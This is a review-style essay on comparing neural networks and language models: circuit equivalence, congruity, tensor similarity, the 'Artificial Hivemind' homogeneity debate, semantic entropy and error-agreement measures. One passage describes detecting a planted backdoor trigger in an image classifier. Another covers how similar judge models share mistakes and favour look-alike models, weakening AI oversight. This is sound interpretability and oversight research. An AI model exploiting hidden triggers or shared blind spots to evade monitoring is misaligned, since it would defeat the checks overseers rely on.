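Even with the prompts fixed, a model may not have a unique circuit or a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. Rai and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Chen and colleagues, who found that circuits that share few connections can support the same task.

In the experiment with mixed tasks, for example, all three circuits had the same number of connections, so the mixed circuit included only 43% of those in the addition circuit (the 28% in both the addition and binding circuits plus the 15% only in addition). Yet it was just as faithful on addition, so the other 57% were unnecessary for that task, at least when the connections from the binding circuit were present.

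*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, uses a simple example to show how two explanations can both be right. In it, a network has to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. One half of the network sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, 3 and so on, the other half looks for duplicates, and the network outputs the average of their answers. "It sorts the list" and "it looks for duplicates" both accurately describe steps in the network, and both predict its output.

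If each of two models has ten equally faithful circuits, an analyst can compare 100 pairs and inflate the apparent similarity by reporting only the closest match. A less similar pair would be just as valid and would suggest that the models work differently. A useful baseline is the similarity between two circuits from the same model, since we can hardly expect circuits from different models to be more similar than that.

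### When two algorithms count as the same

Because a single circuit doesn't determine an algorithm, Sun and Toneva compare sets of networks. They call an algorithm that explains a network an *interpretation*, and they call any network it correctly describes an *implementation* of it. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

This definition isn't circular, because deciding whether a network implements an algorithm doesn't require knowing which algorithms are equivalent. But it depends on how much detail an interpretation must include. Sun and Toneva prove that if analysts may choose any level of detail, any two models with the same outputs have a common interpretation, a single step that turns the input into the output. "Same algorithm" would then mean no more than "same behaviour", so the analyst has to fix the level of detail first.

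Their measure, *congruity*, estimates whether two models have equivalent interpretations without finding out what those interpretations are. For models A and B, the steps are:

1. In each model, find components that don't affect the behaviour.
2. Make variants of each model by changing those components. The variants should still implement the original algorithm.
3. Take two variants of A and one of B, run them on the same inputs, and measure how well a linear map can turn one variant's activations into another's, in whichever direction works worse.
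4. Give a score of 1 if the first variant of A is at least as close to the other variant of A as to the variant of B. Otherwise give 0.
5. Do the same with A and B swapped.
6. Repeat this many times and average the two kinds of score separately, to get p for A and q for B.

The result is

congruity = 1 − |p + q − 1|

If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, a variant is closer to its own set about half the time. Then p and q are both 0.5, and congruity is 1. If every variant is closer to its own set, p and q are both 1, and congruity is 0. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, it is 0.3.

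In this formula, p and q can cancel out. Suppose the variants of A are nearly identical, while those of B differ so much that each is closer to A than to the other variants of B. Then p is 1 and q is 0, and congruity is 1 even though the two sets are easy to tell apart. Reporting p and q separately would reveal this.

The variants also determine how detailed the comparison is. Changing only a few heads treats most of the network as part of the algorithm, while allowing larger changes makes the comparison coarser. An analyst using congruity therefore doesn't have to write down the algorithm, but still has to decide which changes would leave it the same.

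### Six algorithms with known answers

Sun and Toneva tested congruity on the task of checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six algorithms for it. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, such as by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates. One of these replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list. For example, it turns 3, 1, 2 into 2, 0, 1, but it turns 1, 2, 2 into 0, 1, 1, where the repeated 1 reveals the duplicate.

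They converted each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 further networks to implement it, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms.

This is a good test because the researchers knew the right answers in advance and networks with the same algorithm had very different sizes. Its main limitation is that they trained each network to match the intermediate steps of its algorithm. Ordinary training has no such target, so two ordinary models might carry out the same steps with activations that are harder to relate by a linear map.

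A mid-range score such as 0.43 is also hard to interpret without a baseline from the same experiment. Here it separates algorithms that share a first step from algorithms that have little in common. In another experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. The score over all tokens was 0.48, which they used as the control level when looking for kinds of token that scored higher, such as full stops and closing brackets.

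### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on indirect object identification. They made ten variants of each model by replacing the activity of heads outside the circuit with activity from a prompt in which the names were swapped. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between families. In their slides, they describe this as "matching prior circuit-level findings".

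Sun and Toneva use those earlier findings in two ways. They take the expected answer from them, since earlier studies found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. According to the main text, they also take the circuits from them, and the circuits determine which heads they could change to make variants. According to an appendix, however, they identified the important heads with a method that the earlier studies had used.

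In either case, this doesn't guarantee the result, because the calculation does not use the expected grouping and the score between families could have been high. But a shared method can introduce the same error into both the expected answer and the variants, for example by overlooking an important group of heads in Pythia. The agreement is therefore weak support for the earlier circuits.

A more serious problem is that the models expected to use different algorithms also belong to different families. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in their training data and design details too, so a measure that detected only the family would give the same pattern. The test with six algorithms avoids this problem because the networks for each algorithm varied widely in size. For pretrained models, a better test would compare two models from one family that use different algorithms, or two from different families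 that use the same one.

The high scores within families are stronger evidence than the low score between them. A variant of a pretrained model keeps all the model's weights and differs only in the activity of some heads, so it should usually be closer to that model than to any other. This pushes congruity towards zero for any two separate models, yet models of different sizes within a family still scored highly. Some pairs from different families also had unusually high scores, namely Pythia 160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia 410M with GPT-2 small, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

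They also prove limits on how far apart two sets of implementations can be. The upper limit adds the difference between the models' activations to the spread within each set, so two models with identical activations could still have different algorithms if each algorithm allows very varied implementations. The lower limit is meant to show that very different activations imply different algorithms. It subtracts an allowance from the difference in activations, but a lemma in the same paper shows that, under the same assumptions, the difference never exceeds the allowance. The lower limit is therefore never above zero and can't show that two algorithms differ, so the case for congruity rests mainly on the experiments.

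### Comparing functions from their weights

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) presents *tensor similarity*, which uses only the weights to compare what two networks compute over all possible inputs. It doesn't require choosing prompts, pairing components or fitting a map. The method works for networks built entirely from addition and multiplication, whose outputs are polynomials of their inputs. The polynomial's coefficients form a *tensor*, a table that can have more than two dimensions, and tensor similarity is a form of cosine similarity between two such tables.

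The simplest building block takes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them. Suppose the first sum in network A is just x₁ and the second is x₂, while network B has them the other way round. Both compute x₁x₂, but their tables of coefficients are different:

- A has a 1 in row 1, column 2, and zeros elsewhere.
- B has a 1 in row 2, column 1, and zeros elsewhere.

The ordinary cosine between these tables is 0. Tensor similarity first averages the entries for x₁x₂ and x₂x₁, so both tables have 0.5 in each position and the cosine becomes 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove the same step works for larger polynomials. A score of 1 means one network's outputs are a fixed positive multiple of the other's on every input.

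The version they use has another interpretation. It equals

E[A(x) · B(x)] / √(E‖A(x)‖² × E‖B(x)‖²)

where E is the average over inputs x whose entries are independent random numbers from a normal distribution. For instance, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂ + x₁² have a similarity of 0.5. Nobody has to generate the random inputs, because the average can be calculated from the weights one layer at a time.

This makes the measure useful for detecting behaviour that a test set misses. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network to read house numbers, then continued training it with some images that had a small black diamond in the corner and were labelled 9. The network learned to classify 96% of the images with a diamond as 9, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They then calculated how much more similar saved copies of the network were when they came from the same period, before or after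 this change, than when they came from different periods.

| Measure | Difference between within-period and across-period similarity |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Ordinary cosine between weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |

The outputs show the change most clearly, but only to someone who already knows about the diamond. Tensor similarity detects the change without any images. The figure for the digit 9 calls for more caution, because in practice an analyst would not know which digit to examine. *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, a forum post about the paper of the same title, acknowledges this and suggests tracing the change back to the responsible weights.

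In another experiment, the researchers added digits to the training data one at a time, removed the 9 and then restored it. After the removal, the part of the tensor for the digit 9 grouped the network with those not yet trained on a 9. Further training on the same data caused no such change. Since the researchers knew when each digit was present, this is a fairly independent check of the measure. They also applied it to a network learning modular addition and found that the network kept reorganising after it had started to answer new problems correctly. In a small language model, the measure showed sharp transitions that other measures blurred, but the researchers say they did not investigate what had changed.

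All these experiments compare saved copies from a single training run. The neurons mostly keep their places within a run, so even an ordinary cosine between weights can be informative. Tensor similarity's main advantage is that it ignores how a network arranges its neurons, which would matter more for networks trained separately. The mathematics guarantees this advantage, but the experiments don't test it.

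The measure also compares functions, so it doesn't show whether two networks reach the same outputs by different steps. If one network computed x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ as two products and another as x₁(x₂ + x₃), their similarity would be 1. Sun and Toneva wanted to avoid this case, where the same algorithm means only the same behaviour. An analyst could learn more by comparing parts of the two networks, but would then have to choose which parts to pair.

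Its largest limitation is that it needs networks whose operations are all polynomials. Most current language models use other operations, such as the softmax in their attention heads. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that networks without these operations can perform comparably, but they acknowledge that developers may have little reason to adopt such networks if they perform worse.

Comparing all inputs is also a choice. In the comments on the forum post, one reader objected that most of the measured difference between two language models would come from their behaviour on random strings. One of the researchers replied that they consider this an advantage, and that an analyst could instead weight the measure by the statistics of a chosen data set. Random strings are worth including when searching for a hidden trigger. Someone who wants to know whether two models handle ordinary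 English alike would need the weighting, and would have to decide which texts count as ordinary English.

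## Written answers grouped by the measure that scores them

Tensor similarity needs a model's weights, which the developers of many widely used language models keep private. Anyone can compare these models' written answers without the weights. If a question has one right answer, an analyst can check whether two models chose the same option. But a request such as "Write a metaphor about time" has no options, so the analyst needs a rule for deciding when two differently worded answers express the same idea.

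### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. They collected about 26,000 such requests from real chatbot conversations and used 100 for their main experiments. They tested more than 70 models and described 25 in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times, with settings that made its word choice fairly random.

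They compared the answers with a *text embedding* model, a network that maps texts with similar meanings to vectors that point in similar directions. For each model and request, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of the 50 answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. For reference, pairs of answers drawn at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

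Their best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. They plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions and saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They also found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average. They worry that people who rely on such models will start to think and write more alike.

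### A baseline of different ideas

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated answers set too low a baseline. Two answers to the same request will share a topic, some vocabulary and probably a format, which raises their cosine similarity even if their ideas are completely different. A fairer null baseline is the similarity between two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief.

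The critics used 50 of the original requests and answers from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues gave them. They identified pairs of answers with different ideas in two ways. For all 50 requests, they clustered the embeddings and took pairs from different clusters. For 15 requests, they had a language model label each of 100 answers per request with one core idea, then took pairs with different labels. The table compares the results with Jiang and colleagues' figures for *min-p* sampling, a method meant to make a model's answers more varied.

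| Pairs of answers | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | not given | 0.05% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different labelled ideas | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, same model, min-p sampling | not given | 81% | 61.2% |

A cosine of 0.8 is much weaker evidence of a shared idea than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests, because between a fifth and a third of the pairs with supposedly different ideas also exceed it. But the original pairs exceed it 1.9 times as often as pairs from different clusters and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different labels. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this part of the effect is real. They also used their own requests to measure the similarity within each of 15 mostly newer models, and got an average of 0.805, close to the original result.

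The ratios are rough. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61.2% as a share of response pairs, but their stated method counts requests by their average similarity. A request with an average of 0.82 would count as above the threshold even if 40% of its pairs were below it. If the 61.2% is a share of requests, the share of pairs could well be lower, and so could the ratios. Without min-p sampling, the corresponding figure was 79%, which would raise the ratios to about 2.5 and 4.

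The new baseline also weakens the claim about different models more than the claim about a single model. Average similarity between models ranges from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is almost exactly the similarity of a typical pair of answers with different ideas. The less similar pairs of models may therefore have little in common beyond having answered the same request.

The finding about eight models has no proper baseline either. If the 50 answers were drawn at random from 25 models with 50 answers each, any one model would be missing about 12.5% of the time, so about 22 models would appear on average. If every model wrote in its own separate way, only one would appear. Eight is between these extremes, and nobody has measured how many models would appear if all 25 gave varied answers to the same request.

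### Which way the circle pushes the baseline

The baseline made from clusters is partly circular, because the same embeddings determine both which answers have "different ideas" and how similar those answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the baseline as internal to the embedding. Whether the circularity helps or hurts their argument depends on the kind of mistake the clustering makes.

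Suppose three pairs of answers express different ideas, and their cosines are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. The correct baseline is the average, 0.70. A clustering algorithm tends to group close answers, so it might put both answers of the last pair in one cluster. That pair then drops out, and the baseline falls to 0.65. This mistake weakens the critics' case, because a lower baseline makes the original similarities look more impressive.

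The opposite mistake is to split one idea across two clusters. If the algorithm puts two river metaphors with a cosine of 0.85 in different clusters, their pair is added to the three correct pairs and the average rises to about 0.74. This favours the critics, because it counts repetition of one idea as similarity between different ideas.

The second mistake is a serious possibility here. The critics first used an algorithm that finds dense groups of answers without being given the number of groups. It gave an unusable result for 34 of the 50 requests, so they switched to another algorithm and set the number of clusters to five. If nearly every answer to a request expresses one idea, dividing the answers into five clusters will mostly separate versions of that idea. The baseline would then be highest for the requests on which the models agree most.

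Schaeffer and colleagues checked whether using five clusters affected the result. The median cosine was 0.715 with three clusters and 0.728 with eight. It was 0.737 for the 16 requests on which the first algorithm worked, so the forced split does not seem to have raised the overall figure. These checks show that the result is not sensitive to the number of clusters, but the clusters may still not correspond to ideas, since even three would be too many for answers that all share one idea.

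The text-based labels avoid this circularity and give a lower baseline, especially above 0.8, as we would expect if the clustering had split some ideas between clusters. But the labels cover only 15 requests, and the typical similarity between clusters ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 across requests, so the choice of requests could also explain the difference. Comparing both methods on the same 15 requests would help separate the two explanations.

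The critics also tested how well cosine distinguishes pairs that share an idea from pairs that don't. Given one of each, cosine ranked the pair that shares an idea higher about 73% of the time under the language model's labels, where guessing would give 50%. Under the cluster labels the figure was 78%, a result they call partially circular. Cosine therefore contains information about ideas but makes many mistakes about individual pairs.

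### One dominant metaphor

The claim about two clusters of time metaphors also depends on the analyst's method, which affects how many clusters are found. A two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the differences between the embeddings. In the critics' data, the two dimensions accounted for 25% to 41% of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding model.

Clustering the embeddings without first reducing them to two dimensions also gives varying numbers of clusters. On 750 time metaphors from the critics' 15 models, three algorithms found 31, 11 and 14 clusters. On samples of the same size from the 43 models, the same algorithms found 16 to 18, 2 to 3 and 1 to 3. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the lowest counts to neighbouring clusters merging. If it rests on embeddings alone, their conclusion that there are many clusters is therefore less secure for the original authors' 43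 models than for their own 15.

Their stronger evidence comes from what each answer compares time to. Claude Fable 5, a language model made by Anthropic, read the answers and recorded every comparison, without using embeddings. The table shows the percentage of answers that contain each comparison.

| Time compared to | 15 models, all 750 answers | 15 models, 617 answers with one metaphor | 43 models, all 2,150 answers |
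|---|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |

The percentages in the first column add up to more than 100 because 132 answers offered several metaphors to choose from. Five models wrote all of these answers, so much of the variety in that column comes from their habit of listing options.

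The river dominates in every column, and the weaver is never the second most common metaphor. Describing the answers as two clusters is therefore misleading, but the correction makes them look more uniform. To measure the spread, the critics calculate an *effective number*, the number of equally common metaphors that would give the same diversity. For answers that use a single metaphor, it is 1.86, compared with 2 for two equal clusters.

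Answers about time are also unusually uniform. When Claude Fable 5 labelled the main idea in metaphors for 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time, compared with 23% of those about nature. Only "change" had a higher share, at about 72%.

Sharing the data made much of this re-evaluation possible. The closest thing to a reply from Jiang and colleagues is a more cautiously worded version of their paper. The critics quote the paper as saying that the answers "form just two primary clusters", while the cautious version refers to two visually prominent regions of the plot. It also describes the unrelated answers as a reference for the scale of similarity and "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence". In this version, Jiang and colleagues concede two of the critics' main points without citing the critics, but they leave the measured similarities and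 the general conclusion unchanged.

### A different embedding

An analyst can also check a result by repeating the analysis with a different embedding model. This shows whether the result depends on how one model measures similarity, but different embedding models may have the same faults.

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 32 models to 10,000 prompts from public benchmarks. They embedded every answer and, for each pair of models, averaged the distance between the two answers to each prompt. Models from different developers' families tended to be closer together in more recent releases. Three other embedding models gave almost the same ranking of pairs by distance (rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93) and the same trend over time.

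This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one embedding. It doesn't establish that the models' ideas are converging, because models could also become closer by adopting a similar style or by getting more answers right on the many benchmark questions that have a fixed answer.

Thresholds are harder to transfer between embeddings than rankings. The same answers had an average within-model similarity of 0.805 in the embedding used by Schaeffer and colleagues and 0.831 in another. A rule such as "similar above 0.8" therefore means something different in each embedding, and researchers have to recalibrate it against judgements of which answers share an idea.

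### A language model as the judge

Researchers increasingly ask a language model to make those judgements. Claude Fable 5 wrote none of the 43 models' answers, so its labels for the new baseline are reasonably independent of them. Its labels for the time-metaphor answers are less independent, because Anthropic made both Claude Fable 5 and six of the 15 models that wrote those answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues reject having a language model rate how similar other models' answers are, partly because such judges prefer text that resembles their own. They argue that labelling is different because anyone can check a label against the text. This is convincing for the river metaphor, which is usually easy to recognise, but less so for a "core idea", because deciding that two answers share a label is itself a judgement of similarity. A judge that notices small differences will identify more ideas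 and therefore more pairs of answers with different ideas, and many of those pairs will be very similar.

The critics' reliability checks mostly measure consistency. Among the 15 models' answers, the labels for identical answers in different batches agreed in 116 of 118 pairs, although most of these answers were short and easy. A separate reader that saw only the text chose a main metaphor already on the label list for all 100 sampled answers from the 15 models and for 96 of 100 from the 43 models. But that reader was also a language model, as were the auditors who reviewed the labels, so agreement between them cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. The researchers labelled only 15 answers by hand, as examples.

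The choice of judge can also change whether an intervention appears to work. When the critics asked the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, a measure of how many dimensions the pooled embeddings occupy rose from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of ideas, as judged by the language model, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant, although the most common idea did become less common. The language model also left many more answers unclassified under the new prompt, so it may have missed some new ideas. On this evidence, the prompt makes the wording and imagery more varied, but it is unclear how many ideas it adds.

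Human judgements would provide a more independent check. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a classifier from earlier work, trained to recognise when people consider two answers equivalent. Given one equivalent and one non-equivalent pair from new examples, it ranked the equivalent pair higher 81% of the time. They recommend collecting human judgements of how similar current models' answers are and testing which automatic measures agree with those judgements.

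### What people would answer

Human judges could tell us whether two model answers share an idea, but we would need answers written by people to know whether models repeat ideas more than people do. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, and human writers might choose it often too. If 85% of people did, the models would be reproducing human habits, but if only 20% did, the models would be much less varied than the people whose writing they might replace.

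Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests but suspected that language models had written most of them, so they did not use the answers as a baseline. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares model answers with human ones. Repeated answers from the same model had an average cosine similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for different people's answers to the same prompts. Basque was the only language in which the human answers were more alike than the model answers.

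This supports the claim that models are unusually repetitive, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers sampled each model repeatedly, while the human answers came from about three different people per prompt. One person asked for 50 metaphors might also repeat herself. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and most pairs of models were still more similar than the human average. With only about three people per prompt, though, the study is weak evidence of how often a large group would choose the same idea.

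The human average of 0.657 also can't directly replace the critics' baseline of 0.70 to 0.72, because the prompts and languages differ. A matched test would give people and models the same requests, embed all the answers the same way, and have human judges group them without knowing who wrote what. Researchers could then compare the share of answers that express the most common idea, without choosing a cosine threshold.

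### Semantic entropy

Judgements of sameness also affect *semantic entropy*, a common method for detecting when a language model is unsure. Kuhn and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024. The model answers the same question several times. It is probably confident if the answers differ only in wording, but it may be guessing if they differ in meaning.

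The usual way to group the answers is *two-way entailment*, which counts two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes the procedure, in which a judge compares each new answer with one representative of every existing cluster. The answer joins a cluster if it and the representative imply each other, and starts a new cluster if it matches none. The judge can be a small network trained to recognise entailment or a general language model such as GPT-3.5.

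*HalluScan* (2026) calculates the entropy from the number of answers in each cluster:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the answers in cluster k. The entropy is 0 if all the answers are in one cluster and rises as they spread over more clusters. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of meanings, like the effective number of metaphors above. *CoE* (2026) sets out another version, which gives more weight to answers to which the model assigns a higher probability.

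Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Five answers are "Canberra", three are "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory", and two are "Sydney". A judge that treats both Canberra answers as equivalent makes clusters of eight and two, so

H = −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50

A stricter judge might not treat "Canberra" as equivalent to the longer answer, which also mentions the territory, because the longer answer implies the shorter one but not the reverse. The clusters would then contain five, three and two answers. The entropy would be about 1.03, so the model would appear twice as uncertain even though its answers haven't changed.

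The order of the answers can matter too. Suppose a judge treats two dates as equivalent if they are at most one year apart, and the answers are 1911, 1912 and 1913. If 1912 comes first, the other two dates are compared with it and join its cluster, so the entropy is 0. If 1911 comes first, 1912 joins its cluster but 1913 starts a new one, and the entropy is 0.64. The first and last items in a chain of matches need not match each other, although the method assumes that they do, as with the circuits for neighbouring positions in a list.

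Using a judge to define the clusters is not a fault in itself. Researchers mainly use semantic entropy to predict wrong answers, and they can test those predictions against known correct answers. If high entropy reliably predicts errors, the clusters are useful even when some groupings are questionable. The circularity matters more if someone uses the entropy as direct evidence of how many meanings a model expresses, or if the judge that groups the answers also decides which are correct.

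### How much the choice of judge matters

Changing the judge can have little effect when answers are short. *Anchor and Check* (2026) compared methods for predicting whether an answer is correct on two sets of factual questions. Its standard rule treats answers as equivalent only if they match exactly after minor tidying. Replacing this rule with a small entailment network made every agreement-based method worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points. No difference between methods over the full set of experiments changed by more than 0.4 points.

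The entailment network was meant to improve on exact matching by recognising paraphrases, but in a check of 200 pairs it had merged, 8% were clearly wrong. According to the paper, these results apply only to the network it tested. Exact matching would be a poor rule for longer answers, because two paragraphs with the same meaning almost never use exactly the same words.

Some researchers compare answers by their embeddings instead, which again requires choosing a threshold. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers whose cosine similarity is above 0.75, a value chosen after native speakers evaluated the results. Basing the threshold on human judgement is better than adopting a round number, but the value applies only to that embedding and to similar answers.

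*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic clusters of answers with a human rater's. A language model judging entailment and a method based on embeddings each agreed with the rater on roughly 80% of pairs. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so at that rate each method would group about nine pairs differently from the rater. Two very different methods can therefore be about equally accurate but not accurate enough to replace a human rater on any particular question.

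The kind of mistake a judge makes matters as well as the number. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) studies judges with known error rates and shows that if a judge confuses some pairs of meanings more often than others, the best achievable estimate of semantic entropy can improve at a different rate with more answers. For example, a judge that often merges "Sydney" with "Melbourne" but never with "Canberra" poses a different statistical problem from one that confuses all three equally. In practice, researchers must also estimate the error rates, since nobody observes the meanings directly.

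Even a perfect judge would leave some errors. If a model gives a certain wrong answer 5% of the time, about 60% of samples of ten will not include it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) reports that McCabe and colleagues showed the usual estimates of semantic entropy are too low and proposed a correction based on an estimate of the number of meanings. Counting paraphrases as separate meanings raises the entropy estimate, so a plausible value could result from two errors that cancel.

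Semantic entropy also describes only one model at a time. *CoE* points out that two models can each have an entropy of zero and still give different answers. To detect this, an analyst has to pool both models' answers and use one judge to group them. A judge that merges answers too readily would make the models look more confident and more alike.

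## Agreement between models in errors and tool use

Multiple-choice questions, unlike open-ended requests, don't require a judgement about whether two answers mean the same thing. The models' answers are already paired by question, so the analyst doesn't search for the best match or fit a map, and the answer key comes from outside the models. Selection inflation and fitted agreement therefore don't arise. The difficulty is deciding how much agreement to expect from models that have nothing in common except their accuracy.

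### Agreement beyond accuracy

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. If each answers 90% of questions correctly and their successes are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions. If each is 50% accurate, both will be right on 25%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives these figures as the least agreement to expect by chance. Also counting the questions that both models get wrong as agreement raises the figures to 82% and 50%.

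*Error consistency*, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020, corrects for this chance agreement:

error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. If a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies, the share expected by chance is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Two models with 90% accuracy that match on 91% of questions score 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. Two models with 50% accuracy must match on 75% of questions to get the same score.

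Error consistency treats all wrong answers as equal. If two models fail the same half of the questions but always choose different wrong options, they still get a perfect score of 1. Goel and colleagues correct this with *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA), which also takes into account how confident the models are. It uses the same formula with two new terms:

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

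c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

The sum runs over the options o of a question, and p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give each option. For each model, p̄ is the average probability it gives to the correct option, and n is the number of options. The new c_obs is how often the models would agree if each sampled an option from its own probabilities. The last factor in c_exp assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

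Because CAPA uses probabilities, it depends on confidence as well as agreement, and it can rise just because models become more certain. In an example from the paper, two models answer two questions with two options each. The first option is correct for the first question, and the second option is correct for the second. One model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Both choose the first option both times, so their error consistency is 1, but their CAPA is only 0.21. By the same formula, the first model scores only about 0.49 when compared with itself.

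### What the independence assumption leaves out

Both scores assume that an independent model is equally likely to be right on every question, but questions differ in difficulty. Suppose two models always get the same 80 of 100 questions right, and each independently has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 20 right. Both have 90% accuracy, and on average they match on 90 questions, the 80 easy ones and half of the hard ones. Their error consistency is then 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, although they have only the set of hard questions in common. A plausible wrong option can raise CAPA in a similar way, because independent models may both choose it.

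Shared failures are a problem whatever their cause when one model is meant to catch another's mistakes. But before treating a high agreement score as evidence of similar training or similar internal methods, one has to rule out that the models fail on the same items just because those items are hard.

### Judges and shared mistakes

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study language models that mark other models' answers. They calculated the similarity between nine judges and 39 other models from their multiple-choice answers to 8,707 questions that also make sense without the options. The judges then marked the models' free-text answers to the same questions as right or wrong, without an answer key.

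Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%). After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations for individual judges were between 0.35 and 0.65.

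They call this *affinity bias*, after the tendency of interviewers to favour candidates who resemble them. Shared mistakes could explain the correlation more simply. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answer. If it accepts whatever matches that answer, its marks also measure agreement, so they will correlate with CAPA even if the judge has no preference for similar models. Overrating models that share its mistakes is still a practical problem, but the correlation alone is not evidence of an additional bias.

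Another experiment tests CAPA more independently. The researchers trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones, and the larger models improved more on tasks where the two had lower CAPA scores before training. The correlation between score and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. Because CAPA isn't calculated from the improvement, this result supports the idea that a low score reflects real differences in the models' knowledge.

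The paper's most worrying result is that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Error consistency, which ignores confidence, rose too, so confidence can't fully explain the result.

Shared difficulty is harder to rule out. The researchers sorted questions by how many of the models answered them correctly, and found that average similarity was about the same at each level, though slightly higher for the hardest questions. But this measure of difficulty comes from the models' own answers. The averages also combine all five accuracy groups, so they don't show whether the trend persists among equally hard questions. Difficulty ratings from people, or from models outside the comparison, would allow a better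 check. The trend may have changed since the study, because its strongest models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, are now far behind the best ones.

### Whether a model predicts itself best

Similarity can also be something to control for. In Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, the question is whether a model's statements about language reflect special access to its own internal knowledge. The researchers tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways:

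- The direct preference is the difference between the log probabilities that the model gives the two sentences.
- The prompted preference comes from asking the model which sentence is better, and comparing the log probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". The researchers averaged this over both orders of the sentences.

If a model can introspect, its prompted preferences should correlate better with its own direct preferences than with another model's. But this could also happen because the same training shaped both sets of preferences, in which case a second model with nearly identical training might be just as easy to predict. The test therefore has to compare each model with very similar models, which requires a definition of "similar".

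Song and colleagues used two measures of similarity between models. The first ranks pairs by family: a model and itself, copies trained from different random seeds, the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model, other models in the same family, and unrelated models. The second is the correlation between two models' direct preferences.

The first definition depends on the researchers' assumptions about what makes models alike. The second needs no such assumptions, but it uses the same direct preferences that the prompted preferences are meant to predict. This overlap doesn't guarantee the result, because the second definition doesn't use the prompted preferences. The researchers also compared the two definitions. Measured similarity was significantly lower for every kind of pair than for a model paired with itself, except for copies trained from different seeds.

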